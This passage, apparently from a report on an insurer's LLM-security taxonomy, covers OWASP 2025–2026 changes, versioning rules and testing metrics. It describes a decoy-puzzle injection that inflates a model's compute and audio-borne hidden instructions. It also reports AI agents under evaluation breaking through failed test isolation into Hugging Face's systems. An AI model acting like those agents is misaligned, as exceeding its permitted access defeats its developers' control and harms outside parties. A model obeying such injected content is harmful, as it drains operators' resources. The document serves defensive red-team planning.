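Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) found that OWASP's 2025 list, MITRE ATLAS and a Cloud Security Alliance threat taxonomy all include attacks that exhaust a service or run up its costs. Yet none of the 50 defences they reviewed addresses such attacks, and only five of the 120 studies deal with availability and cost.

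The finding by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence that researchers have neglected the problem than that companies have no defence against it. Their review covers research on language model services and leaves out general cloud security, so it could easily miss the quotas and spending limits that companies already use on ordinary servers. They also say that their counts for less-studied subjects are lower bounds.

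Ordinary quotas, however, can miss a single request that causes excessive work. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack in which someone hides a decoy puzzle in a document the model will read. The model works on the puzzle before answering, and its answer stays the same, but in one set of tests it took up to 46 times as long. A garage could put such a puzzle in an invoice, and when an honest customer uploaded it, the insurer's quota would count one request. Invicti reports that OWASP, in its 2026 edition, considers limits on the number of requests insufficient and also recommends spending caps, token-counting controls and automatic cut-offs for agents. The insurer's test for W-19, in which one request can cause unlimited work, should therefore include an uploaded puzzle as well as a long typed question.

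### Testing against new incidents

Every three months, the insurer can take about ten newly published incidents and vulnerabilities, remove their labels and have two testers classify them. The testers also check whether the insurer's current test would have caught each flaw in its own pipeline. If no entry fits, the taxonomy has a gap. If an entry fits but the test would have passed, the test needs to be improved. For example, instructions hidden in an audio file belong under W-13, but a test that uses only typed messages and invoices would miss them.

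The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the company's systems after the test's isolation failed. The insurer's method already treats its model as a possible attacker, but mainly because outsiders may get text into the model's input. The insurer gave less thought to a model that attacks something while carrying out a task from its own developers.

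The taxonomy covered this only partly. Whatever flaws the agents exploited at Hugging Face might fit existing entries, such as W-12 for missing or incorrect access control, but the failed isolation fits none of the 21 entries well. W-17 is a poor fit because it compares a tool's access with the current user's, and a test may have no user. The insurer's inventory of the claims assistant also doesn't include a test environment.

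The insurer's own tests are much more modest, but they could do harm in a similar way. If a red team tests the assistant while the tool connection is live, a successful attack could send a real customer's file to a real address. The insurer therefore adds W-22, a model under test that can reach systems outside the test. The repair is to block outside connections and use invented claims and a dummy e-mail system. The test environment is a separate system, so it gets its own inventory.

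### Rules for changing entries

Adding W-22 changes the taxonomy, and later changes could make old records hard to interpret. The insurer calls the version with 21 entries 1.0 and follows these rules:

| Change | Identifier | Old records |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording with the same scope | Stays the same | Stay the same |
| New entry | Next unused number | Someone re-examines the findings in "other" |
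| Wider or narrower scope | New number, and the old one retires | Someone re-examines this entry and its neighbours |
| Split | Two new numbers, and the old one retires | Someone reads each record and chooses |
| Merger | One new number, and both old ones retire | A program can relabel them |
| Retirement without a replacement | Stays on the list with a date and reason | Keep their label |

A change in wording alone raises the taxonomy's version from 1.0 to 1.1. Any change that could move a finding to a different category raises it to 2.0, because it can affect comparisons between years. Each record keeps its original label and version alongside any new ones.

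Splitting an entry takes more work than merging two, because someone has to decide where each old record goes. If the insurer merges W-08 and W-19, which both concern missing limits, every old record goes to the same new entry. But if it splits W-17 into tools that can read too much and tools that can change too much, some old records may mention only "too much access", and nobody can relabel them without finding out what happened. The insurer should leave those under the retired W-17 instead of guessing.

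An entry can stay in the taxonomy when it no longer applies to one system. If the insurer stops fine-tuning the claims assistant, W-02 becomes "not applicable" there, but it may still apply to another system.

The owner should review an entry on its review date, and earlier if developers change an affected component, a supplier changes its model, a test fails or a published catalogue changes its matching entry. The whole taxonomy needs a review when more than 5% of findings end up in "other", the limit the insurer set when testing its categories.

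### From OWASP's 2025 edition to its 2026 edition

OWASP's latest revision shows why the identifiers matter. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them and renamed one. Several also became broader. The table follows Invicti's account:

| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | Change in scope or emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | Adds attacks through images and audio, and instructions that persist in memory |
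| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | None reported |
| Excessive agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | Refers to the agentic list when the model acts for itself |
| Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | Includes misplaced trust in models and other files |
| Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Adds tampering through fine-tuning |
| Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | Emphasises attacks that are cheap to make and expensive to answer |
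| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | Adds wrong actions by software that relies on the output |
| Hidden context exposure, formerly system prompt leakage | LLM07 | LLM08 | Covers all hidden text, including tool descriptions |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | None |
| Improper output handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | Adds command-line terminals and programs that load outside resources automatically |

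Suppose the insurer stored only the category number. In its 2025 report, LLM06 covers excessive agency and has eight findings. In its 2026 report, LLM06 covers unbounded consumption and has two findings, while excessive agency has moved to LLM03 and risen to nine. A manager who compared the two LLM06 figures would wrongly conclude that the problem had shrunk by three-quarters. These figures are invented, but the mistake would be easy to make with real ones.

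Readers of published research could just as easily confuse the numbers from the two editions. Maiorano's paper and the review by Zhou and colleagues both use the 2025 numbers, although the review appeared three months after the new edition. Maiorano writes that LLM06 requires the full set of defences. A reader who looked up LLM06 in the 2026 edition would think this claim was about exhausting a service's resources, when it is about the tools a model can use.

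Storing the year with the number prevents this confusion, but it doesn't make counts comparable between editions. Prompt injection is still LLM01, but in 2026 a tester might count a hidden instruction in an audio file that they would have left out in 2025, so the total could rise although the assistant hasn't changed. When a new edition comes out, the insurer can classify one year's findings under both editions and compare the totals to see how much of any rise comes from the new definitions.

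Categories can also disappear between editions. Real Python reports that the 2025 edition dropped model theft. Unbounded consumption now covers part of it, including, according to Infosecurity Magazine, copying a model by sending it many requests. Stealing the parameter file by breaking into a server doesn't fit there, so a program can't move every old record on model theft to that category.

### Measuring the work

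The insurer needs a few figures to show whether anyone is using the taxonomy and whether it still works. The figures here are invented.

| Measure | Insurer's figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grid questions answered | 30 of 36 (83%) | Whether the answers are right |
| Grid questions tested | 12 of 36 (33%) | Whether the tests passed |
| Entries tested in the past year | 9 of 22 (41%) | How hard the testers tried |
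| Findings in "other" | 4 of 50 (8%) | Findings that testers forced into an entry |
| Median time from report to classification | 2 working days | Whether the classification was correct |

The insurer has reviewed 83% of the questions about its twelve components but tested only 33%. It should publish both figures, because a manager who saw only the first might think the work was nearly complete. If four of the twelve tests failed, the insurer has evidence of a working control for only eight questions, or 22%.

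Even at 83%, there can be a large gap. The six unanswered questions might be spread over six components, which would leave six of the twelve with all three answers. Or they might be all the questions about two components, which would leave ten with all three answers and two that nobody has examined. The insurer should therefore also report how many components have all three answers.

Questions marked "not applicable" also need a rule. If six of the 30 answers are "not applicable", the insurer could count them and report 12 tests for 30 questions, or 40%, or leave them out and report 12 tests for 24 questions, or 50%. Either figure is acceptable if the report explains the calculation and the insurer uses the same method every year.

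The 8% of findings in "other" is above the insurer's limit and leads to a review. A lower share is not always better, because testers can reduce it by filing awkward findings under the nearest entry. A short median time can also come from careless work. The insurer can check for both problems by having a second tester reclassify a random sample.

### The danger of a list that looks complete

A long, mostly completed checklist may discourage people from looking for vulnerabilities that aren't on it. Real Python describes OWASP's list as a coverage checklist for security teams, and a tester working through 22 entries to a deadline may well stop after the last one.

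Using more catalogues doesn't fully solve this, because they can all omit the same thing. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations. None requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens the supplier billed. An insurer that mapped its entries to all seven could still miss the possibility that its fallback model is not the one it paid for.

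The best reply is that a list also makes omissions visible, as the empty row for the experiment-tracking software did for the insurer. But it does this only for components and weaknesses that someone has thought to include.

The insurer can reduce the danger by reserving part of each red-team exercise, perhaps one day in five, for testers who work without the taxonomy. They get the system and a goal, such as obtaining another customer's file, and classify what they find only afterwards. To see whether the taxonomy narrows the search, the insurer can have half the testers start without it and half start with it, then swap. If testers find more unlisted flaws when they start without the taxonomy, the insurer should hand it out later in every exercise.
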